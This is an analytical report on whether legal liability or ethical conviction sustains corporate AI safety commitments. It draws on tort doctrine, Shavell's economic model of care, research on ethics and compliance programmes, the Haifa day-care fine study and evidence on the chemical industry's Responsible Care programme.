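# Legal Liability and Ethical Conviction as Foundations for Corporate AI Safety Commitments

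## What makes a safety commitment last, and how to test it

A safety commitment is a company's public or contractual promise to do, or not do, something to prevent harm. Chemical manufacturers, online platforms and AI developers have made such promises, often with no statute requiring them. In May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 technology companies had agreed to AI safety commitments. The companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds for severe risk, and potentially to halt development if they could not control the risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024), a newsletter article on the agreement, objected that companies could break it without serious repercussions, and that profit motives can erode safety practices even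 where intentions are good.

Companies make safety commitments for two broad reasons. A company makes a liability-driven commitment mainly to reduce its legal exposure, which is the chance that it will have to pay damages or fines, or obey a court order, because of what it did or said. It makes a conviction-driven commitment mainly because its leaders or staff think it is right, without a law requiring it. Most commitments involve both motives.

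A safety commitment, whether it rests on legal liability or ethical conviction, is durable if the company still keeps it in substance after it has become a disadvantage. Symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts a policy or programme that looks like a safeguard but changes little in practice, does not count. Much of the disadvantage, especially in AI, comes from competitive pressure, meaning the business, staff or standing that the company expects to lose to rivals that do not share the commitment.

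### The main forms of legal exposure

Negligence is the most general basis for liability. An injured person can sue a company by showing that its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as a whole as the current US default for governing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

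Product liability covers harm caused by defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Under its stricter versions, the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether even ordinary software is a product or a service.

A deception claim is a legal claim that a company misled the public, for example by promising safeguards it did not have. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a case in which the court allowed expert opinion that the defendant had advertised compliance with a technical standard without testing for it. Such claims depend on a gap between what a company says and what it does, and the company can close that gap by changing either one. The threat of a deception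 claim therefore gives a company a reason to keep its conduct in line with its published commitments, but much less reason to keep the commitments unchanged.

Regulators can impose penalties even if no injured person sues. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), gives the example of a political consultant who used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission used a 1991 law on automated calls to fine the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million.

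### How a voluntary practice becomes the standard of care

A promise that no statute requires can still acquire legal force, because judges and juries in negligence suits consider what others in the same business do when deciding what reasonable care would have been. According to Wildeford, this usually happens after some companies adopt a precaution against a recognised risk, experts come to regard it as sound, and it becomes common in the industry, though not necessarily universal. A person injured by a company that skipped the precaution can then point to the omission as evidence of negligence. Wildeford builds on van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that existing tort law offers a way to hold AI companies responsible for careless development and for failing to install reasonable safeguards against misuse.

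The classic authority is a 1932 decision, *The T.J. Hooper*. Tugboat owners had not fitted their boats with radio receivers, so the crews missed weather reports warning of a storm. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners negligent, observing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Custom is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but courts make the final decision. A company therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally lax.

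Judging by the technology cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, this mechanism is weaker in practice than the optimistic account suggests. They found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to lose it. In one decision, the court treated a company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive. In another, a suit over purely economic losses, the court refused to find that a company's alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy created a legal duty. The sample is fairly small and leaves out unreported cases, but the pattern recurs in industries from railways to medical devices.

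Courts find custom persuasive largely because it reflects experience of past accidents, and AI practices are also too new to reflect much of it. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter litigation mainly through expert witnesses, who might cite them to show that a precaution was feasible. That role may still help safety commitments last, because a developer that abandons a safeguard it once operated has left fairly good evidence that the safeguard was feasible. Legislatures can strengthen this effect by writing a practice into law, since breach of a safety statute can establish a lack of due care (negligence *per se*). Compliance, however, usually gives only partial protection, because courts treat the statute as a minimum.

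### What liability is worth to a company

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set out the economic model that many later writers use. A firm decides how much to spend on care, x, so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) · q · min(H, A)

Here p(x) is the chance that harm occurs, which falls as spending on care rises. H is the size of the harm, q is the chance that the firm is held liable if harm occurs, and A is the firm's assets. The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because a firm cannot pay more than it has.

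The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) · H, the cost of care plus the full expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of spending would reduce expected harm by one dollar, so −p′(x) · H = 1. The firm replaces H with a smaller number, q · min(H, A), and stops at −p′(x) · q · min(H, A) = 1, the level of care that would be best for society if the harm were only that large. The two levels are the same only if liability is certain and the firm's assets cover the whole harm.

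Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 1%. If liability is certain and the firm has ample assets, the safeguard saves it 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, a year in expected damages, which is twice its cost. Small changes in conditions would reverse the decision to adopt it.

| Conditions | Expected damages saved per year | Cost to the firm per year | Worth it to the firm? |
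|---|---|---|---|
| Liability certain, assets ample | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Chance of liability 0.4, assets ample | $8 million | $10 million | No |
| Liability certain, assets $300 million | $6 million | $10 million | No |
| Liability certain, assets ample, delay also loses $15 million of business | $20 million | $25 million | No |

For a company with ample assets, the $10 million safeguard stops being worth the money once the chance of liability drops below one half. The chance can be that low for ordinary reasons. Shavell mentions harm that victims cannot easily trace to its source and harm spread so thinly that nobody bothers to sue, both common with health and environmental risks. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. A legislature can also lower the chance of liability deliberately, as the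 US Congress did when it gave online platforms immunity for much of what their users post.

The $15 million in the last row is different because it is business lost to rivals. The firm's loss is mostly somebody else's gain, so the safeguard may well be worth its cost to society even if it isn't worth it to the company. A law that covers the whole industry has an advantage here over a promise by one firm. If the rivals face the same exposure and delay their products too, much of the $15 million loss disappears.

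### Companies too poor to pay

Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when it could not pay the damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident costing $100,000 exactly like one costing $30,000. By the same logic, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

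This applies to large firms too. Ramakrishnan notes that some of the worst harms from AI would bankrupt even the richest developers, and gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets facing a possible $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An advanced regime costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A risk-neutral developer would therefore add the cost of each regime to the expected loss of its own $5 billion. The totals are $60 million for the basic regime, $75 million for the advanced and $205 million for the comprehensive, so it chooses the basic one. The comprehensive regime would be far better for society when the full $200 billion loss is counted.

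Both Shavell and Ramakrishnan hold that a negligence rule does better here, because a firm that takes due care avoids liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. Ramakrishnan concludes that the rule gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes, but the figures support this only for the advanced one. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer will pay $50 million for it to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. If they require the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer would rather risk being found negligent. A negligence rule can therefore induce more precaution, but there is still a limit to what a developer will spend.

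A firm with few assets has little reason to buy full liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the firm is, and to weaken it when they cannot. Direct regulation avoids the problem of limited assets, because the firm must meet the standard before any harm occurs. But regulators often know less than the firm about its particular risks, so in Shavell's 1983 model it is generally best to use both liability and regulation.

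Fear of damages should work best at keeping a safety commitment in place when the harm is moderate, traceable and within the company's means to pay for. It should work least well for catastrophes and for companies already short of money. For example, Character.AI, a chatbot company that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

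The model leaves out two effects, one that strengthens liability as an incentive for safety and one that weakens it. Lawsuits damage a company's reputation as well as its finances, and Ramakrishnan cites empirical work suggesting that the reputational risk deters companies more than the financial one. Legal exposure may therefore deter them more than the formula implies. But a developer's own test results can become a plaintiff's evidence, so a company that cares only about liability has some reason not to investigate a risk or record what it finds. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling in AI, where the public relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers.

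### What conviction is worth

A company acting from conviction keeps a promise as long as C is less than L, where C is the yearly cost of keeping it, including business lost to rivals, and L is the most that the people in control of the company are willing to give up for it. No court is involved, so the promise can cover harms that nobody could trace and risks that no legislature has yet considered.

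A founder willing to sacrifice $30 million a year would keep the same safeguard, which costs $10 million plus $15 million in lost business, even with no prospect of a lawsuit. If a rival speeds up its releases and the lost business grows to $25 million, the total cost rises to $35 million and the founder drops the safeguard, with no change in beliefs. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma: all the companies would be better off if all kept strong safety practices, but each can gain an advantage by cutting its own. Complaints in several suits against OpenAI allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by one day, and that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If that is right, a small competitive advantage outweighed a good deal of testing.

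The limit L can also change, because it depends on who controls the company, and control can change through sales, new investment, boardroom disputes and retirement. If the founder in the example hands over to owners who would give up only $5 million, the promise fails even with no rivals. Employees who would resign over a broken promise also make it more expensive to break, so their conviction can bind an executive who does not share it, for as long as the company needs them.

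In reality, legal liability and conviction add together, so moderate amounts of both can sustain a commitment that neither would sustain alone. A company keeps its promise when C is less than the expected damages it avoids plus L. In the example, where keeping the promise costs $25 million and liability would be $20 million, the leaders' conviction need only be worth a little over $5 million if liability is certain. If the chance of liability is 0.4, their conviction must be worth more than $17 million.

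### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Because legal and ethical motives add together, outsiders have trouble telling them apart. When a company keeps a promise that requires only a modest sacrifice, an observer learns that its motives were strong enough together, but not how much each contributed. The company's own statements don't help much either, because firms with different motives may publish the same policy. A firm worried about juries and regulators has strong reason to talk about responsibility, and a firm whose leaders sincerely care about safety may talk to shareholders about legal risk, since that is the argument shareholders accept.

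Legal and moral motives also mix inside companies. Ramakrishnan observes that, under a negligence rule, a general counsel can tell the firm's leadership that following best practice offers some protection against ruinous liability. An employee who wants better testing for moral reasons would be wise to use the same argument. The resulting memo would show a legal motive even though a moral one might have prompted it.

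The absence of a specific statute also doesn't show that a company acted from conviction. A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety article pointed out that breaking a voluntary promise can lead to deceptive advertising claims, shareholder lawsuits and a loss of trust among employees and regulators.

### Three questions for each case

Conduct under changed conditions is better evidence than explanation. The cases in the following sections therefore face the same three questions.

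- **Who could punish a breach?** The answer may be a court, an agency, a business partner with a contract, or only the public and the company's own staff. The likelihood of punishment matters as much as its size, and so does the company's ability to pay.
- **What did keeping the promise cost?** This includes direct spending, delay, lost customers and ground lost to rivals. A promise to do what the company would have done anyway tells us almost nothing about durability.
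- **What happened when the cost or the legal threat changed?** A new competitor, a lost contract, a court ruling or a repealed rule can each serve as a rough experiment.

If a company keeps a promise through a steep rise in cost while nobody outside could punish a breach, conviction is the most likely explanation. If it drops the promise soon after a legal threat recedes, with costs otherwise steady, the threat was probably the main reason the company had kept it. In many cases, the causes are harder to separate. For example, a change of government can weaken enforcement in the same month that a rival releases a better product. It helps to look at when the company changed course and to compare it with companies that faced only one of the changes. It also helps to check what the company does as well as what its policy says, since it can cut the testing behind a policy without changing the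 text, or delete a pledge and behave much as before.

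## Research on ethics and compliance programmes inside companies

Large companies run ethics and compliance programmes to guide how their staff behave. These typically include a code of conduct, training, a channel for reporting misconduct, and discipline for breaking the rules. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared programmes that rely mainly on the threat of punishment with programmes that appeal mainly to values. This resembles the comparison between legal liability and ethical conviction, except that an employee decides whether to comply and the employer is the authority.

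### Punishment and shared values

The usual starting point is Lynn Sharp Paine's *Harvard Business Review* article "Managing for Organizational Integrity" (1994), which contrasts programmes that aim to keep a company out of legal trouble with an approach based on integrity. The integrity approach still takes the law seriously, but it makes managers responsible for ethical behaviour and tries to define the company's guiding values and habits of thought. Paine hoped that ethics would then become the way the organisation normally works instead of a burdensome constraint.

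Later researchers call the two types compliance-oriented and values-oriented. In a compliance-oriented programme, according to Weaver's *Encouraging ethics in organizations* (2014), the company writes rules, watches for breaches and disciplines offenders, and employees may conclude that what matters is not getting caught. A values-oriented programme works by getting employees to see the company's values as their own. Weaver mentions a company that closed its executive dining rooms, which helped show that its talk of mutual respect applied to everyone.

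The two types can coexist up to a point, since a company sometimes has to discipline or remove people who flagrantly violate its values. Weaver concludes from earlier research that a code of conduct has limited influence on behaviour, if any, unless the organisation's wider climate supports it.

### What employee surveys found

In *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*, Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999) surveyed employees at six large US companies about seven outcomes, including the amount of unethical or illegal behaviour, whether employees would report violations, and whether they would bring management bad news. Killingsworth (2012), a compliance lawyer, reviewed this research in *Modeling the Message* and reported that a values-oriented approach was associated with better results on all seven outcomes and worked better than a compliance-oriented one.

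The researchers also measured nine features of company culture, such as fair treatment of employees and open discussion of ethical issues. Each feature had a significant positive relationship with all seven outcomes, and together the nine had a larger effect than the type of programme.

The most damaging factors were employees' belief that the programme existed only to protect top management from blame, and a culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest. The first finding is awkward for liability-driven commitments. Two companies could install the same training and reporting channel, one for legal protection and the other from conviction, and the first company's version might work less well simply because its staff guessed the reason.

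Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, found a similar pattern within one large financial services company. Employees who saw its programme as affirming ethical values gave more favourable answers on seven outcomes the company wanted. Seeing the programme as focused on compliance, through rules and monitoring, was linked to more favourable answers on only four.

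Steven Blader and Tom Tyler of New York University asked the more general question of why employees follow rules at all. They describe two studies in an article for NYU Stern, the university's business school. In the first, 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank returned a confidential questionnaire. They rated, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), how often they followed their supervisor's policies, followed company policy when nobody would know, and neglected the rules.

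Blader and Tyler then compared two sets of possible explanations for employees' behaviour, and found that ethical judgement predicted it better than punishment and reward did. Ethical judgement covered whether employees shared the company's values and whether they thought its managers had a right to set the rules, which the researchers called legitimacy. Punishment and reward covered whether a supervisor would notice a breach and how much the consequences would hurt.

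The second study covered employees from many industries across the United States. It included 4,430 employees and ratings from 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for PR's summary, *Employee Rule Adherence*. In the employees' own reports, ethical judgement again predicted all three kinds of behaviour, but so did the expectation that a supervisor would notice. Punishment and reward had more influence than ethical judgement on ordinary compliance, a result Blader and Tyler had not predicted. Ethical judgement had the greater influence on whether people followed the rules unobserved and whether they broke them.

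That difference could matter for safety commitments because outsiders can check whether an AI developer has published a test report but can't easily check how hard its staff looked for problems. If the pattern carries over to AI, the threat of punishment might be enough to make the developer publish the report, but how thoroughly its staff search would depend more on ethical conviction.

Killingsworth summarises the two studies as showing that internal motives drove more than 80% of compliance choices, and fear of punishment or hope of reward less than 20%. This overstates the findings, because the studies used regression to measure how well different attitudes predicted differences between employees, and that method cannot show how many individual choices each motive drove.

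All of these surveys collected data at a single point in time, and most asked the same people about the company and about behaviour, so employees who like the company will tend to rate both favourably. Causation could run the other way, because a values programme is easier to run in a company that already has honest staff. None of the researchers assigned programmes to companies at random, and they measured how employees perceived a programme, which may differ from what the company designed.

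Blader and Tyler's second study used supervisor ratings, which reduces the risk that employees flatter themselves. But supervisors can't directly know what employees do when nobody is watching, which is when ethical motives are supposed to matter most. The surveys are fairly good evidence that employees behave better in companies they consider ethical and fair, but much weaker evidence that a company could improve behaviour by switching from one type of programme to the other.

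### When a fine becomes a price

Punishment might do harm as well as good if it weakens moral motives that people already have. Economists call this crowding out, and the best-known evidence comes from day-care centres. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents arrived after the 4 p.m. closing time, so a teacher had to stay with the children.

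For four weeks, the researchers only recorded late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and kept the other four as a control group. The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. By comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. After twelve weeks, the centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The averages below come from the published figures for each centre.

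| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that fined parents for it, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. In a preliminary draft, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) also reported a seventh centre with the fine, where lateness hardly changed. That centre is missing from the published results, apparently because its records were incomplete. Including it would lower the averages to 7.8 before the fine and 14.9 during it, still close to double.

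Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and conclude that they cannot tell from their data which is right. In the first, parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In the second, parents did not know what would happen if they came late, because the contract did not specify it, and they may have feared something serious, such as the centre excluding their child. Once the centre announced a small fine, they could infer that nothing worse was coming. Both explanations can account for the lateness that persisted after the fine was removed, but only the first involves the crowding out of moral motives.

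The size of the payment seems to matter too. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave participants 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were told nothing about payment for answers. They also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

A French town got the opposite result with a different design. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, examined the 32 children's centres run by Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining parents who collected their children late in January 2013. Late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40%. The town had consulted parents in advance and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the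 town could exclude a child. This simple before-and-after comparison of one town can't show which feature mattered, but it does show that a penalty need not undermine the norm it is supposed to enforce.

Killingsworth applies the Haifa result to companies. He argues that an employer that presents compliance as a matter of personal risk and reward implies that compliance is negotiable, and so invites misconduct whenever the reward is large and detection is unlikely. But *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, by Ethical Systems, lists whether too much emphasis on compliance crowds out ethics inside companies as an open question.

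The result may not hold for a company as a whole. The Haifa parents faced a trivial fine and knew the centre would notice if they were late, whereas a company may face a ruinous penalty but have a fair chance of escaping it. Large companies also employ lawyers to estimate legal risks, so they probably weigh many obligations by their financial cost even before a new penalty is introduced.

The explanation based on information applies more easily to companies. A company facing an undefined legal threat may act cautiously because it cannot rule out a severe penalty. If a regulator then settles for a modest fine, the company learns roughly what a breach costs. A weak penalty could therefore damage a safety commitment more than an untested threat would, and repealing the penalty later would not restore the earlier caution.

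Legal incentives may help most where moral motives are weak. Killingsworth cites research by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel on whether people report illegal conduct. Incentives made a substantial difference when people did not find the violation morally offensive. When they did, they were much more willing to report it, and incentives added very little. This suggests that a legal duty would improve compliance with a dull obligation, such as record-keeping, more than with a promise that staff already care about.

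### Programmes that exist for show

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made a more basic objection in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). In areas including environmental and employment law, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has an effective compliance programme. But courts have trouble telling whether a programme prevents misconduct, and can more easily check for a written code, training records and a reporting channel. A company can have all of these without changing how anyone behaves. Krawiec argued that many programmes are largely for show, so the law deters too little misconduct while companies spend heavily on programmes that may not work.

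In Shavell's model of liability, a cosmetic programme lowers q, the chance that a court holds the company liable, but leaves p, the chance of harm, unchanged. Such a programme is worse than a waste of money, because the lower q also gives the company less reason to pay for real safeguards.

One reason to expect this, according to Weaver, is that companies, courts and politicians all need to show others that they are doing their jobs, and formal policies and counts of investigations are relatively easy to show. Official US guidelines mention promoting an ethical culture, but the specific practices they recommend are mostly rules, monitoring and discipline.

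Stated values can be equally uninformative. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), in *The Value of Corporate Values*, compared the values that large US companies advertised on their websites with those their employees held. They found that 85% of the companies advertised values, most often innovation and integrity, but that the advertised values did not correlate with those held by employees or even managers.

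The evidence on whether programmes reduce misconduct is mixed. Killingsworth describes a 2007 study by the Corporate Executive Board, a business research firm, in which differences in compliance controls did not appear to have a meaningful effect on how much misconduct employees observed. The strongest predictor of misconduct was fear of retaliation for speaking up. A KPMG survey, however, found that employees at companies whose programmes met all nine of its criteria saw less misconduct and were much more likely to believe that their company would protect a whistleblower. But KPMG sells compliance advice, and its survey, like the academic ones, does not establish that the programmes caused these differences.

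US prosecutors have partly accepted the criticism. The Department of Justice's guidance on evaluating compliance programmes, last revised in September 2024, tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme has adequate resources and works in practice. That should make a programme that exists only for show less valuable to a company under criminal investigation, if prosecutors can distinguish it from one that works.

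### Competition and moral behaviour

Competitive pressure could break a safety commitment by raising C, the cost of keeping it, or by lowering L, the amount that the people in charge are willing to sacrifice for it. In the second case, competition would change people's values as well as their circumstances. Adam Smith thought that markets had a civilising effect, while Karl Marx expected them to bring out the worst in people.

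Experiments have not settled the matter. In a study by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Follow-up studies with other designs cast doubt on how robust the finding was and what it meant.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each independently design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants among the experiments. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, at £0.10 each, and the competitive version added a £0.70 bonus for reporting more than a randomly chosen rival. This design measured immoral behaviour by how far participants exaggerated. In another design, people first did a tedious task, with or without a £10 prize for the best performer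 in a group of 25, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. The effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022), or −0.086 when the researchers analysed every experiment in the same way. Researchers typically call even an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would act less morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

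The results varied considerably between designs. Eight of the 45 gave at least suggestive evidence of harm from competition, and two of benefit. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment drawn at random from the set could plausibly produce anything from a moderate negative effect (−0.477) to a smaller positive one (0.308). The half of the designs that other teams had rated highest for quality showed no clear effect.

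Readers should be wary of dramatic results from one experiment. Killingsworth, for example, describes a study by Scott Reynolds and colleagues in which business students playing managers read a memo from their chief executive and later filed an insurance claim. Some memos praised a culture of doing whatever it takes to compete. Students who received that version and strongly believed that business is inherently moral were 33 times more likely than the average participant to inflate the claim. The memo may well have had an effect, but one experiment cannot show that the effect is generally that large.

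The pooled study also bears on the difference between C and L. In 26 of the designs, moral conduct affected a participant's chance of winning, so competition could put those who behaved well at a disadvantage. In the other 19 it did not, so any effect of competition had to come through people's motives. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups of designs, although they had limited statistical power to detect one.

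The participants in these experiments were anonymous strangers competing online for small prizes, whereas a frontier AI developer might expect to lose billions of dollars, or its best researchers, by keeping a promise that its rivals do not share. The small average effect suggests that competition in itself does little to corrupt people's values, but the experiments provide almost no evidence about how many people would keep a commitment when they had that much to lose. Markets can also magnify small differences between people, since one company that drops a costly safeguard puts pressure on all the others to do the same.

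### From employees to companies

Most of the research on these programmes measures whether employees follow their company's rules, but safety commitments often fail when the company's leaders change the rules. Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, explicitly assumes that leaders want their employees to follow the rules, and sets aside the case in which leaders create an unethical climate for personal profit. He suggests that appeals to ethical judgement could also help legal authorities motivate corporate leaders, but his evidence comes from employees.

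The distinction affects how to read the findings on legitimacy. Blader and Tyler measured legitimacy partly by whether employees agreed that disobeying a supervisor is seldom justified. Employees who strongly agree will probably follow a safety rule while it is in force, but they might cooperate just as faithfully when management replaces it with a weaker one. Treviño and colleagues found that unquestioning obedience was among the most harmful features of a company's culture.

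Staff are more likely to protect a commitment if they believe in it independently of management and are prepared to object. The closest measure in these surveys is willingness to report violations and bring managers bad news, which was higher where employees saw the programme as values-oriented. But someone senior still has to act on the bad news, which may be expensive.

To learn whether leaders will bear that expense, researchers would have to follow a company's public promise and record what happened as the cost of keeping it rose. Studies of environmental self-regulation come closer to this than the employee surveys do, because they track how companies behaved after joining a voluntary scheme.

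## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is a set of safety and environmental codes that chemical companies must promise to follow to belong to their trade association. Economists have compared pollution and accidents at members' plants with those at other chemical plants, using US data from 1987 to 2010. These data provide an unusually long record of what companies did after making a promise.

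The programme began in Canada, where the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979 that members were free to ignore. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe how the association made it stricter. A dozen companies signed in 1983, after the extent of the chemical contamination at Love Canal, in New York State, became clearer. The following year, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the association made signing a condition of membership. The main US association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in 1989.

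US members accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, the handling of products after sale, and emergency planning with local communities. They listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

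At first, each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the report, with no outside check required. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it had not expelled anyone for this by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, since it often restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

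### Why companies joined

Reputation was the most obvious motive. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about the company, while people further away judged it by the whole industry. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry began to regulate itself. Companies therefore had good reason to care about each other's conduct, and the programme seems to have given them some protection from each other's accidents.

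A bad reputation also made new regulation more likely. Canadian executives had watched rules multiply in the United States and hoped that voluntary action would prevent the same at home. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, suggests that codes like these serve mainly to deflect regulation. Givel, cited in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used the US association's once-confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

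Liability seems to have mattered less, and it gave companies reasons both to join and to stay out. Several Canadian companies were reluctant to sign the original statement, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it as the standard of due diligence after an accident. But once the codes were common practice, membership could help a company defend itself against a negligence claim.

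The Canadian association also described the programme as an ethic and a set of moral obligations, and some executives may well have meant it. But a company that mainly wants a better reputation doesn't necessarily need cleaner plants. King and Lenox contrast the industry with fishermen, who suffer directly if they overfish their own waters. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through public opinion, which its trade association can try to influence without reducing pollution.

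### What happened to pollution

Industry pledges like Responsible Care invite free-riding. Every company benefits when the public trusts the industry more, including those that spend nothing to earn that trust. Heavy polluters may join to hide among cleaner companies, and any member may adopt the codes on paper without putting them into practice. The largest companies have the most to lose from a bad industry reputation, so they may find the effort worthwhile even if others free-ride.

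King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government database in which factories report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest were the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

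Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a statistical method that removes permanent differences between firms. This test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

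The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully advertise large reductions that it would probably have made without the programme.

Companies may also have joined because they found pollution unusually hard to reduce, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) addresses this with instrumental variables, which here are factors that affect whether a plant's owner joins but do not directly affect pollution at that plant. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join but would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

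The data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme, and raised pollution intensity, which adjusts for the scale of production, by 15.1%. Since pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, the increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

The size of that increase is uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution intensity, and only some of their models showed a 7–9% increase in air pollution intensity. Both versions and King and Lenox's study found that the programme did not reduce members' pollution.

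### What happened to accidents

The same two economists reached a more favourable result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants actually had more of these, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 elsewhere. But after the researchers corrected for which companies chose to join, they estimated that membership had reduced accidents by 69.3%. The table uses figures from their presentation, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

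| Accidents per 100 member plants per year | Estimate without the programme | Estimate with the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of related safety rules | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

The first two rows cannot both be right. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so members could not have had 6.70 of them per 100 plants but only 4.31 accidents in total. The researchers estimated each row separately from a small number of accidents (304 in all), and the first two results are significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%.

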